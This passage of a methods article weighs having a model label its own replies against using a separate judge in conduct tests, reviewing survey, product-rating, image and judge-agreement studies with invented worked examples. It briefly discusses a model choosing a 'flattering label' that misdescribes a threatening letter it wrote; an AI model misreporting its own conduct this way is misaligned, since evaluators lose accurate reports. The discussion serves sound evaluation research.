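| D: declines | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The differences add up to 0.30, so the distance is 0.15. At least 15% of the replies would have to change category to turn one set of shares into the other. In the table, the model declines 25% of the time in the test and 10% in plain chat. B's share is unchanged, but the format could still have moved some replies out of B and others into it.

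Sampling error pushes the distance up. Two sets of replies from the same format will rarely have identical shares, and because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, chance differences can't cancel out. With $n$ replies per format and no real difference between formats, the average distance is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi n}}\sum_k \sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

For the plain-chat shares above, this gives about 0.13 with 50 replies per format, 0.09 with 100, 0.05 with 400 and 0.03 with 1,000. A measured distance of 0.15 is therefore barely above the noise with 50 replies per format. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts in the four categories, gives p = 0.16 for that distance with 50 replies and p = 0.015 with 100. An evaluator can also estimate the noise by running plain chat twice and calculating the distance between the two runs.

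When there are many different requests, the evaluator should calculate a distance for each one as well as for the whole set. The format might make the model refuse more often on one request and less often on another, and pooling the replies would hide both changes. If the judge mislabels replies at random, the two sets of shares will also look more alike than they are.

A small distance between the two sets of replies shows only that the categories and instructions had little effect on how the model answered these requests. Both sets answer the same invented messages, so the check can't detect a change caused by an artificial request, a missing system prompt or the lack of a second turn.

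Real conversations can address some of this. Li and colleagues describe a method that Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025. Researchers take a real conversation, remove the assistant's last reply and have the model under test write a new one. An evaluator could compare those replies with replies to the invented requests, as long as both sets cover similar situations. But the rest of the conversation still contains another model's writing. Li and colleagues found that these traces affected whether models took a conversation for a test, even when up to nine of the latest messages had been replaced. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family where possible.

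No published study appears to have compared plain-chat replies with one-call replies in this way, so we don't yet know how much a visible list of categories changes how a model treats a user. The closest evidence is from Raman and colleagues, who compared answers with and without visible options, but they measured accuracy on questions with right answers.

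## Do labels obtained this way agree better with an outside standard?

Sometimes they do. Labels produced after written text matched people's product ratings more closely than labels produced without it, and were more accurate for photographs of birds and flowers. But in the largest comparison, on political surveys, writing first generally did not improve on a well-designed method of getting the label alone. These studies compare labels with people's recorded answers or the correct class for an image, and none tests how a model treats a user.

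### Thirty-two million simulated survey answers

Ahnert and colleagues gave models a first-person description of a real survey respondent, with details like age, party, ideology and home state, and had them predict that person's answer. For one survey, the description ended with "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for". The outside standard is the answer the person gave.

The researchers used four surveys:

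- ANES 2016, an American election study (4,270 people, one question about their vote, three options)
- GLES 2017 and GLES 2025, two German election studies (1,976 and 6,771 people, one question about their vote, nine and ten options)
- ATP 2021, an American opinion panel (500 people, seven questions about social and cultural change, a five-point scale)

The study tested ten open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, counting two Qwen models twice because each ran with reasoning on and off. It used eight ways of getting an answer and collected 32 million responses in all. Three of the eight, described in the first section, matter most here. In restricted choice, the model gives only a label. Restricted reasoning adds a field in which the model first reasons about the options. In open-ended classification, the model writes freely without seeing the options and then classifies its own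 text.

The main score is macro F1. For each option, F1 combines how many of the people assigned to it really chose it with how many of the people who chose it the method found. Averaging over the options gives a small party as much weight as a large one. A regression then estimates how much each method adds to the score compared with first-token scoring, after allowing for the model and the way the options were presented:

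| Method | ANES 2016 | GLES 2017 | GLES 2025 | ATP 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted choice | 0.148 | 0.242 | 0.218 | 0.015 |
| Restricted reasoning | 0.138 | 0.219 | 0.196 | 0.052 |
| Open-ended classification | 0.127 | 0.215 | 0.184 | 0.037 |

Whether writing first helps depends on the method it is compared with. Open-ended classification did better than first-token scoring on all four surveys, but slightly worse than restricted choice on three. First-token scoring is a weak baseline, partly because it often gave no valid option and the researchers counted these responses as wrong.

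The three methods did about equally well on vote choice. By plain accuracy on ANES, the gains were 0.110 for restricted reasoning, 0.102 for restricted choice and 0.100 for open-ended classification, but the order depends on the measure. The published significance tests compare each method only with first-token scoring. Open-ended generation took orders of magnitude more computing time than restricted choice.

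The ATP survey is the exception. Both methods that wrote text first did better there than restricted choice, whose small gain was not statistically significant. Similarly, in the same regression, turning on hidden reasoning in Qwen3-32B lowered its score by 0.031 to 0.058 on the three election surveys but raised it by 0.036 on ATP. One possible reason is that a description containing someone's party and ideology makes their vote nearly obvious, while their view of social change takes more reasoning to infer. The gains are small, though, and the ATP results come from only 500 people and one random seed.

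The researchers also checked whether the answers stayed the same when they replaced the full option names with letters or reversed the order. They measured this with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means all versions gave the same answers and 0 means they agreed no more than expected by chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.74 for restricted choice, 0.69 for restricted reasoning and 0.76 for open-ended classification, compared with 0.27 for first-token scoring. Open-ended classification was hardly more stable than restricted choice, despite having an advantage in this test. Its first prompt contains no options, so changing them can affect only the second step.

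For these results, the system prompt told the model that it was a political scientist predicting responses, so the free text is a forecast about somebody else, not a reply to a user and not quite a rationale. Ahnert and colleagues write that tests of model alignment are outside the scope of their study, and that it remains to be shown whether the results carry over to such tests.

### Matching each person or matching the group

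A method can predict individuals well and still get the group's overall split wrong. Suppose 100 voters have identical descriptions, and 60 voted for Clinton and 40 for Trump. A model that always answers "Clinton" is right about 60 people but predicts a 100 to 0 split. If it instead answers "Clinton" at random 60% of the time, it gets the split right, but on average it is right about only 52 people, because 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

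Ahnert and colleagues therefore also compared the share of each answer within groups, such as women or residents of one state. For the election surveys, they used the total variation distance from the previous section, where lower is better. On the two German surveys, open-ended classification reduced the distance by 0.174 and 0.306 compared with first-token scoring, slightly more than restricted choice did (0.165 and 0.287). On the same surveys, though, writing first did slightly worse than restricted choice for individuals.

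On ANES, open-ended classification increased the distance by 0.072. First-token scoring may have an advantage here because it keeps a probability for every option, while the other methods in the table above produce only one answer per person. A fourth method, in which the model states a probability for each option and writes nothing else, gave consistently good results for groups across all four surveys. An evaluator who wants realistic shares might therefore do better to ask for probabilities than for prose.

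### Purchase intent and mapping by text similarity

Maier and colleagues found a much larger benefit from writing first. Their standard was 57 surveys about new personal care products, in which 9,300 people in the United States rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a product. The simulated consumers had the same demographic details as the real participants.

The researchers compared direct ratings with two ways of turning the model's written statement into a rating. In the first, the method from the previous sections, a new instance of the same model rates the statement. In the second, a program compares the statement with reference statements. The first is closer to respond-then-label.

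The program used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers wrote five reference statements, one for each rating, ranging from very unlikely to very likely to buy. If $\gamma_r$ is the similarity between the model's statement and the reference for rating $r$, the probability of that rating is

$$p(r) = \frac{\gamma_r - \gamma_{\min}}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} (\gamma_k - \gamma_{\min})}$$

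where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the lowest of the five similarities. Take invented similarities of 0.70, 0.72, 0.76, 0.82 and 0.80 for ratings 1 to 5. Subtracting 0.70 leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10, which sum to 0.30. The probabilities are then 0, 0.07, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.33. The subtraction is necessary because even opposite statements about buying a product have similar embeddings, and without it all five ratings would get nearly the same probability. The researchers averaged the results over six sets of reference statements.

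Two measures compare the models' ratings with people's. Distribution similarity is 1 minus the largest gap, at any point on the scale, between the share of people's ratings at or below that point and the share of a model's. If nearly all of a model's ratings are 3 or lower but only a quarter of people's are, the gap is about 0.75 and the similarity about 0.25. Ranking agreement is the correlation between people's and a model's average ratings of the products, given as a percentage of the correlation expected if people were surveyed again.

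| Method | GPT-4o: distribution | GPT-4o: ranking | Gemini: distribution | Gemini: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct number | 0.26 | 82% | 0.39 | 80% |
| Statement, then rating by the same model | 0.72 | 85% | 0.59 | 92% |
| Statement, then text similarity | 0.88 | 90% | 0.80 | 91% |

Direct ratings matched the human distribution poorly because the models nearly always chose 3, while people mostly chose 4 or 5. Writing a statement first moved the models away from the middle of the scale, even when the same model then gave the rating.

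The advantage in ranking is less certain. The models in the table saw an image of each product description. When GPT-4o received only the text, its direct ratings ranked the products best, at 90%, compared with 83% for text similarity and 69% for its ratings of its own statements. Writing first still gave a better distribution of ratings.

Some of the advantage of text similarity may also come from spreading each statement over several ratings, which means its distributions can't collapse onto a single number. The researchers also adjusted the reference statements by hand for these 57 surveys and acknowledge that other surveys might give different results.

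A model can also match the distribution well while losing information about how the products differ. When the researchers removed the demographic details, Gemini's distribution similarity rose to 0.91, but its ranking agreement fell from 92% to 50% with the best set of reference statements. People gave most of these products similar ratings, averaging close to 4, so a model that gives every product the same mix of 4s and 5s will match the distribution without distinguishing between products.

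In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) warn that agreement with overall survey results can hide errors in subgroups. They cite a study of simulated American voters in which the correlation with real answers was at least 0.90 overall but only about 0.02 for political independents. In the purchase-intent study, the simulated consumers didn't consistently reproduce differences by gender, region or ethnicity.

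Text similarity looks weaker when researchers check ratings one at a time. Vera Pichardo (*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, 2026) applied it to test responses that each had an expected rating. It gave exactly that rating 65% to 77% of the time, depending on the embedding model, compared with 87% for Claude and 83% for GPT-4o, although the two models' errors had a compressed spread. Vera Pichardo points out that distributions can match even when individual ratings are wrong, because ratings that are too high cancel out those that are too low.

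Another consumer study suggests that the kind of text a model writes first matters. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compares models with people in a 2010 Korean experiment on 12 promotions for instant noodles. The models reproduced preferences under each promotion fairly well, but not the variation in how many packets people bought. Prompting the models to reason explicitly made their answers match the human distributions less well across model families and sizes. Maier and colleagues had instead asked for a brief statement in a consumer's voice, which is closer to a reply than to a rationale. The two studies also differ in their products and measures, so the contrast is only suggestive.

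### Naming a bird before choosing from the list

Image classification has a stricter standard, since each photograph has one correct class. *You May Speak Freely* (Lawrence, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests a two-step method called nlg2choice. A model first answers an open question about an image, such as "What is the species of bird in this image?" The same model then receives its answer and the full list of classes, but not the image, and constrained decoding restricts its choice to the list.

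Without the image, the model can't look again and revise its answer when it chooses a class. It has to base the label on the written answer, apart from whatever it guesses from the list of classes. Labeling the landlord reply in a fresh conversation, without the user's request, would work the same way.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters on seven image collections, which covered birds, flowers, aircraft, cars and food and had between 100 and 1,486 classes each. They averaged each result over 15 wordings of the question. Answering freely before choosing a class, rather than choosing directly, raised average accuracy from 39.5% to 56.4% for Qwen-2.5VL, from 37.0% to 45.5% for Llama 3.2 Vision, and from 17.1% to 24.0% for InternVL3. The remaining mistakes were also closer to the correct answer. When Qwen-2.5VL got a bird's species wrong, it named the right genus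 64% of the time after writing freely and 46% of the time when choosing directly.

In the direct condition, though, the prompt didn't contain the list of classes. The software blocked every answer that wasn't on the list, but the model had no way of knowing which names were allowed. The results for a collection of 200 bird species show how much this mattered:

| Model | Direct, no list in prompt | Direct, list in prompt | Written answer with list in prompt, then class | Free answer without list, then class |
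|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5VL | 40.1% | 38.7% | 41.1% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42.3% | 13.5% | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| InternVL3 | 11.3% | 22.3% | 23.5% | 18.5% |

When the first prompt included the list of classes, Qwen-2.5VL and InternVL3 scored only 1 to 2 points higher if they wrote an answer before choosing a class. Llama scored 33 points higher, mostly because it did so badly when choosing directly from the list. The last two columns compare written answers with and without a visible list. Hiding the list until the second step raised Qwen-2.5VL's score by 19 points, raised Llama's slightly and lowered InternVL3's. When the models classified 102 kinds of flower, hiding the list helped Qwen-2.5VL and InternVL3 but hurt Llama. An evaluator therefore can't predict from these results whether the one-call or two-call version of a test will be more accurate.

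In the direct condition, the instruction to answer with only the species name mattered even more. Without it, Qwen-2.5VL's accuracy on birds fell to 0.9%, barely above the 0.5% expected from guessing. The model would probably have started with a phrase like "This bird is", but the constraint on its output forced it to start with a species name.

Prompts for step-by-step reasoning mostly lowered accuracy. The researchers tried three such prompts, including "Let's think step by step", on the bird and flower questions. Compared with a plain free answer, accuracy fell by an average of 8.0 points for Qwen-2.5VL, 15.2 for Llama and 2.4 for InternVL3. The benefit in this study therefore came from letting the models answer freely rather than from asking them to reason.

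Free answers often didn't contain the required class. Human annotators found that 34.64% of a sample of answers named something outside the list. Some were too specific, such as "Northern Mockingbird" when the list had only "Mockingbird", and others named a close relative, such as the glaucous gull instead of the glaucous-winged gull. The researchers think that the second step often still found the right class in both cases. Other answers contained no usable information or declined the question, so the class chosen in the second step was a guess. When an answer clearly contained a listed class, Qwen-2.5VL picked the right one 97.9% of the time, InternVL3 93.3% and Llama 79.0%. Answers that didn't name a listed class were therefore a bigger problem than errors in reading the class from those that did.

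Replies to the landlord item could also lack the information needed to choose a label. If the model replies "I can help with that, but let's think about the best approach", neither the model nor a judge can tell from that reply whether the model would include the threat, even with clearer categories.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree largely because they compared against different kinds of bare labels. Restricted choice was a strong baseline in the political surveys because the models saw the options and could output only a valid one. In the purchase-intent study, the models had to express an attitude as a number and repeatedly chose 3. In the image study, they were not given the names the software would accept. Writing first helped most where the bare label had an obvious defect, and some of those defects can be fixed more simply, such as by putting the options in the prompt.

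The tasks also differ in what the written text needs to do. The model can recall a bird's name, write it down, and then easily find it on a list. A voter's choice follows fairly directly from their party, so the text may add little. A statement about buying a product expresses a degree of enthusiasm, and the result depends heavily on how someone converts it to a number. The judges in the triage study had a similar problem with conditional advice.

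### Accuracy is not the same as conduct

A model's label can match an outside standard without describing what the model does. In the survey studies, a good model predicts that a particular conservative voter chose Trump or that a particular consumer would probably buy a body wash. Those studies' results would not change if the same model declined to say how it would vote. In the image study, a label is right if it names the bird in the image, even if the model's free answer named a different bird.

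For the landlord item, there is no correct class and no human respondent to match. The relevant standard is what the model writes when a user asks for the letter. To measure it, an evaluator could collect replies in plain chat and have people sort them into the categories without seeing any of the model's labels. Here are invented results for that comparison, with self-labels from a second call about the same replies:

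| Category | Replies, sorted by people | Label-only | Self-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: writes it as asked | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| B: writes it without the threat | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| C: asks a question first | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| D: declines | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The total variation distance from the sorted replies is 0.25 for the label-only answers and 0.05 for the self-labels. In this example, the self-labels reflect the model's conduct much more accurately. None of the studies above made this comparison, so the result could be different for real models.

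Close shares wouldn't show that the individual labels are right. The 0.51 for category B comes from the worked example in the third section. In 6% of all runs in that example, a reply from another category was labeled B, and in 5%, a reply that belonged in B was given a different label. The label was therefore wrong about category B in 11% of runs, although the overall share was off by only one percentage point.

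## Does the label fit the reply it is attached to?

A self-label can be wrong because the model misreads its reply, because the reply doesn't fit exactly one category, or because the model picks the label that looks better. Each kind of error needs a different remedy.

### Three kinds of error

All three can happen in the landlord item:

| What the model writes | Its self-label | What went wrong |
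|---|---|---|
| A letter that ends "I am sure the tax office would take an interest" | B: writes it without the threat | Misreading: the model overlooks the veiled threat |
| A letter without the threat, plus a question about bank records | C: asks a question first | Poor fit: the reply belongs in both B and C |
| A letter that openly threatens to report the landlord | B: writes it without the threat | Flattering label: the model picks the category it expects an evaluator to prefer |

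Poor fit is mostly a fault in the list of categories, and the exclusions from the section on setting up the test reduce it.

Misreading and flattery are harder to tell apart because both can produce the same result, a threatening letter labeled B. The evaluator can show the letter to the same model in a new conversation and present it as another assistant's work. If the model still chooses B, it has probably misread the letter. If it now chooses A, it may have been flattering itself before, although removing the original conversation could also explain the change. The direction of the errors is only weak evidence. Flattery shifts labels toward the categories that look good, but misreading can too, because it is easier to miss a veiled threat than to see one that isn't there.

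No published study appears to have measured how often each error occurs in tests of conduct. The closest evidence comes from tests in which models check or rate their own writing.

### Does a model recognise what it wrote?

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measures how often a model agrees that its own output has the property it was supposed to have. For instance, a model writes an example of the sunk cost fallacy, then is shown the text in a second call and asked whether it is a valid example. The paper reports 3,951 tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

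To compare different kinds of test, they corrected the agreement rate for chance:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{p - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

Here $p$ is the measured rate and $p_0$ the rate expected from guessing, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. Agreement in 94.5% of tests becomes 0.89, and agreement in half of them becomes 0. These are the averages for the ten kinds of test that used yes-or-no questions:

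| What the model had to write | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|
| An example of a concept | 0.89 |
| Something that is not an example of the concept | 0.67 |
| An example and a list of attributes it has | 0.78 |
| An example and a list with at least one attribute it lacks | 0.91 |
| A list of examples | 0.60 |
| A list of properties that the concept reliably has | 0.77 |
| A right answer with correct reasoning | 0.66 |
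| A right answer with wrong reasoning | 0.58 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 0.79 |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | −0.08 |

In the last result, models labeled their reasoning incomplete only about 46% of the time when instructed to leave out a key step. They may have failed to detect the omission, or they may have written complete reasoning despite the instruction and labeled it correctly. The agreement rate can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers mainly checked format when they audited the outputs.

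A similar ambiguity could affect self-labels. A model might plan a letter without a threat, write one that contains a veiled threat, and then choose B because B matches the plan. The label would describe the planned letter instead of the one the user received.

The high scores may also overstate the models' consistency. In all ten tests, the consistent answer was "yes", so a model that said yes to everything would have scored a perfect 1. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully separate consistency from a tendency to agree. A choice among four categories has no "yes" option, so we can't use these scores to estimate how accurately a model would label its own replies.

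The models also differed greatly. When they had to write something that was not an example of a concept, GPT-5 scored 0.91, GPT-5.1 scored 0.70 and Mistral Large scored −0.44. Mistral Large therefore agreed that its text was not an example in only 28% of these tests. An evaluator who has checked one model's self-labels can't assume another model's are equally accurate.

Consistency is also weak evidence that the output was good. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models on a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on medical exam questions (p = 0.036). However, the comparison covers only ten models, and the relationship weakened considerably without the incomplete-reasoning test. Within a single model, consistency on a topic didn't predict mistakes on that topic. Similarly,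 a model in a test of conduct could be fully consistent by threatening the landlord in every letter and correctly labeling every letter A.

### Is self-rating worse than rating by another model?

Vera Pichardo tested whether a model makes special errors when it rates its own text. This study's accuracy figures in the previous section came from 69 responses written by a person. In a further experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 answers to consumer survey questions, each meant to express a particular rating from 1 to 5. Claude, GPT-4o and a text-similarity program then rated them:

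| Rater | Exactly the intended rating | Average error | Variance of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, rating its own text | 73% | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Text similarity | 50% | +0.08 | 0.87 |

Claude and GPT-4o gave the same rating to 86% of the answers, and their errors varied by almost the same amount. Most of the difference between the model ratings and text similarity therefore comes from using a language model as the rater, not from using the model that wrote the text. This is reassuring about misreading, but it is little evidence about whether a model would choose labels that flatter it. Rating a shop review doesn't affect how the model looks, but admitting that it wrote a threatening letter might.

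The low variance measures the spread of errors around the intended rating, not the spread of the ratings themselves, so it means less noise. Claude's ratings were off by one point in 27% of cases and never by more, while text similarity was off by at least two points in about 10%. Vera Pichardo interprets the low variance as a warning that ratings by language models look more precise than they are, but that interpretation is doubtful. It would be more plausible if the ratings had bunched together, as they did when models in the purchase-intent study kept choosing 3.

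Claude's average error is a more serious problem, since collecting more ratings doesn't remove it. If a rater's average error is $b$ and the variance of its errors is $v$, the expected squared error of an average over $n$ texts is

$$b^2 + \frac{v}{n}$$

For a single text, this gives 0.27 for Claude and 0.88 for text similarity, so Claude is much better. As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving only the bias. With these figures, the two methods are equally good at about 14 texts, and text similarity gives a better average beyond that. The calculation assumes that errors on different texts are independent.

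It also assumes that each text matches its intended rating. Claude might have written a mild complaint when asked for a strong one, and an accurate rating of that text would then count as an error. The ratings for the 69 human-written responses are uncertain too, because they came from one person, who considered about 14 of them debatable.

In a control condition relevant to labeling a reply in a fresh conversation, Vera Pichardo removed the survey question and showed the models only the response. Claude's correct ratings rose from 60 to 62 of the 69, and GPT-4o's from 55 to 59. The gains are small, but removing the question did not lower either model's score. A letter to a landlord may also contain everything the model needs to label it.

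### Can a simple program assign the label?

A program that searches a response for the wording of each option would need neither self-rating nor a second large model. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, compared such a program with small neural classifiers they trained for the task. The responses came from models answering a psychological questionnaire, school science questions and harder exam questions with up to ten options.

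The program was right 96%, 90% and 74% of the time on the three sets. The best overall classifier scored 90%, 83% and 65%. But the models were given the options before they answered, so they often repeated the wording that the program searched for. The annotation rules also favoured the program, because a paraphrase that didn't clearly identify an option counted as no answer.

This approach won't work for most replies to users. A letter without a threat doesn't contain the words "writes it without the threat", and searching for "tax" would miss some threats and flag harmless sentences. Stroligo and colleagues note that in earlier work on open-ended questions, trained classifiers did better than a method that needed no training.

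Their data also show that it can be hard to identify responses that don't fit exactly one option. Between 3% and 22% of the responses in each set matched no option or more than one. Three of the four neural designs used an uncertainty threshold to find these responses, and they found none on the science and exam questions. Annotators disagreed on about 1% of the questionnaire responses and about a fifth of the exam responses, and the researchers discarded those cases. The accuracy figures therefore leave out many of the responses that were hardest to classify.

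### When people label their own answers

Survey researchers have tried a version of respond-then-label with people. Respondents answered an open question in their own words and then sorted their answers into categories. When the researchers sorted the same answers using an established codebook, the results differed significantly from the respondents' choices. The researchers' sorting also misrepresented some demographic groups more than others.

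A respondent knows what they meant, so if a researcher codes a short or ambiguous answer differently, the researcher may have misunderstood it. The survey researchers suggest using such disagreements to improve the codebook, and perhaps replacing their own coding with the respondents'. Evaluators can likewise use disagreements to improve their label definitions. If a model keeps choosing C for letters that people put in B, the definitions of B and C may be unclear.

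The second idea applies less well to tests of conduct. Respondents' own readings have special authority in a survey because researchers use it to find out what respondents think. But a test of conduct measures what the user receives, so the evaluator should go by the letter, whatever the model meant to write.

### Checking a sample by hand

To find out how accurate the self-labels are, an evaluator can draw a random sample of replies and have people sort them without seeing the model's labels. A confusion matrix then compares the two. Here are invented counts for 200 replies to the landlord request, which match the shares in the previous section:

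| Category according to people | Labeled A | Labeled B | Labeled C | Labeled D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: writes it as asked | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| B: writes it without the threat | 2 | 90 | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| C: asks a question first | 0 | 4 | 36 | 0 | 40 |
| D: declines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 102 | 42 | 26 | 200 |

The model labeled 174 of the 200 replies (87%) correctly. The most serious errors are probably in the first row, where eight letters contain the threat but have the label B. Reading those letters would show whether the threats were veiled or obvious.

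The matrix also gives the evaluator a way to correct the share of each label. For category B, the true-positive rate $t$ is the share of real B replies that the model labeled B, or 90/100 = 0.90. The false-positive rate $f$ is the share of all other replies that it labeled B, or 12/100 = 0.12. If the true share of B is $\pi$, the observed share is

$$o = t\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the true share gives

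$$\pi = \frac{o - f}{t - f}$$

With the observed share of 0.51 from the worked example, the result is

$$\pi = \frac{0.51 - 0.12}{0.90 - 0.12} = \frac{0.39}{0.78} = 0.50$$

The correction changes little here, but it can matter more when the evaluator compares two conditions. Suppose a new system prompt lowers the observed share of B from 0.51 to 0.35. The corrected share falls from 0.50 to about 0.29, so the real drop is 21 percentage points instead of 16. Labeling errors make differences look smaller, in this case about 0.78 times their real size.

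For the replies from which the sample came, another calculation is usually more precise. People put 90 of the 102 replies labeled B in category B, and 10 of the 98 with other labels. Weighting these rates by the observed shares gives

$$0.51 \times \frac{90}{102} + 0.49 \times \frac{10}{98} = 0.50$$

If the evaluator has 10,000 self-labels and these 200 hand labels, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 2.2 percentage points with this method, 2.9 with the first formula, and 3.5 with the hand labels alone. Even thousands of self-labels add only moderate precision, so a larger hand-labeled sample may be more useful. The second method isn't suitable for the new system prompt, because the share of correct labels among replies labeled B depends on how common B is.

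These calculations require a random sample. If the evaluator picks 50 replies with each label to see more refusals, they need to weight the counts before calculating $t$ and $f$.

### When the correction fails

The first formula is valid only if the error rates from the sample also apply to the replies it corrects, and they may not apply to another model's replies. Suppose a second model also labels 51% of its replies B, but has a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.30. Its true share of B is 0.21/0.65, or about 0.32. An evaluator who used the first model's error rates would report 0.50 and conclude that the two models behave alike. The evaluator therefore needs a separate hand-labeled sample for each model.

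Error rates can also change for the same model. A prompt that mentions safety might make flattering labels more common, and a request with subtler threats might cause more misreading. If the model writes a different mix of replies, $f$ can change even when the model labels each kind of reply as accurately as before. In the matrix, the model wrongly chose B for 20% of A replies, 10% of C replies and no D replies. Suppose a new system prompt leads the model to write B replies in half of the runs and D replies in the other half. The model would label 45% of its replies B, and the formula with the old $f$ would estimate the share of B replies as 0.42 instead of 0.50.

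Using the whole matrix solves that problem. Let $m_{jk}$ be the share of replies in category $j$ that get label $k$. Each observed share is then

$$o_k = \sum_j \pi_j m_{jk}$$

This gives four equations for the four true shares $\pi_j$, and solving them gives 0.50 for B in this example. The method needs enough hand-labeled replies in every category, and 20 refusals are too few to show that the model never mislabels one.

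The correction also becomes unreliable when $t$ and $f$ are close, because dividing by a small number magnifies sampling error. If the model chose B at the same rate after every kind of reply, the denominator would be zero, and no correction could recover the true share. An impossible corrected share, such as the −0.05 that an observed share of 0.08 would give, means that the error rates don't apply or that the samples are too small.

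Even a successful correction changes only the overall shares, so an evaluator who wants to find every threatening letter still has to read the letters or use a judge.

Finally, people can also misread a letter. *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions* compared human coders with statistical models on survey answers. The models made more errors than the people, but their mistakes tended to be similar. If the same is true of self-labels, both the model and the people checking it will miss some veiled threats. Those letters would appear in the matrix as correct B labels, and the formula would still count them as letters without a threat.

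## When is it better to have a separate judge grade the reply?

A separate judge is better when the evaluator wants to know several things about each reply, or wants to grade several models by the same standard. A self-label gives only one category, and each tested model applies the categories in its own way. Judges also make errors, and those errors can change when a developer releases a new version of the judge model.

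### What a judge can record

Suppose the model writes the tenant a letter without the threat, remarks that the tenant should have kept better records, and suggests withholding next month's rent. The self-label B is correct, but it leaves out the scolding and the risky advice about rent because no category covered them. A judge can check separately whether the letter contains a threat, whether it is polite, whether it would work, and whether the reply includes advice that could harm the tenant.

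A model that has just given bad advice may not recognise it as bad when asked to grade it. Questions about quality also give the model more chances to overrate its own reply.

In some tests, the tested model may be unable to label its replies. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the replies into "refused", "complied" and "unclear". Of the 400 Somali replies, 273 were unclear, mostly because they were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. A model that can't write a coherent reply in Somali probably can't label one either.

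### Scoring a reply or matching it to a category

Some judges score how good a reply is, for example from 1 to 5. Others only decide which of several descriptions fits it. Scoring records more, but the judge must decide how much each fault matters.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, used Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge to score the conduct of 24 models in 904 scenarios, many with several turns. For each scenario, the judge received lists of desired and problematic behaviours, marked the ones it found and gave a score from 1 to 5. In one type of scenario, the model criticises a business plan and the user then claims to have experience with start-ups. The judge checks whether the model keeps its criticism or drops it without new evidence.

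The judge's scores correlated 0.84 with people's average scores on 50 scenarios. When the researchers grouped the scores into pass, borderline and fail, the judge and the people agreed on 70%. That figure may be low partly because the researchers deliberately made 30 of the 50 scenarios borderline cases. The judge and the people agreed less on the reasons for the scores. Measured against the majority of human raters, the judge's choices had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.69 for desired behaviours and only 0.11 for problematic ones. An evaluator could therefore use the judge's scores to compare models but shouldn't rely on its list of what a model did wrong.

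Fine-grained scales are also hard for judges to apply consistently. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use stored memories about a user, compared three judges' scores for conduct on a 5-point scale. All three gave the same score in 40% of cases. Grouping the levels into broader buckets raised agreement to 70%.

### STAR: free advice and two possible actions

The method most similar to respond-then-label is STAR, a framework from Google Research and two universities described in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. The tested model gives a user advice in its own words, and a judge matches the advice to one of two actions. In respond-then-label, the tested model would do this matching itself.

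The researchers started with 260 statements from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They kept the 155 that they could rewrite as advice. For instance, they turned a statement about putting yourself in another person's shoes into a recommendation to do so when upset with someone. Gemini 3 then wrote 16 scenarios for each statement, each with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it.

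Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers dropped any that at least one of them rejected, which left 2,262. To test the checkers, the researchers gave them 100 scenarios paired with the wrong statements, and the checkers rejected 87. Ten other people then chose the better action in each scenario.

In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their work schedule or savings. All ten people preferred waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking immediately.

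The researchers collected 20 replies per scenario from each of 25 models, about 1.1 million in total. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, saw the user's message, the reply and the two actions, and answered "action 1", "action 2" or "neither". The researchers checked 100 of its decisions by hand and agreed with all of them, though with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

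The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the tested models. The researchers argue that this matters little because the judge doesn't rate quality, so it has no obvious way to favour one family of models. That is plausible here, since most replies clearly recommended one of the two actions.

When people were evenly divided, on average more than 90% of a model's 20 replies recommended the same action. When at least eight of the ten people agreed, even some of the strongest models favored the other action in 15% to 20% of scenarios.

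### What a forced recommendation leaves out

The judge's task was easy partly because the prompt limited replies to two sentences, required them to recommend exactly one action, and prohibited avoiding the choice. In early trials without these rules, the models often wrote long lists of considerations and concluded that both actions were possible. Even with the rules, the judge couldn't match 4% of replies to an action. The researchers left these out, and 99% of scenarios still had at least ten usable replies per model.

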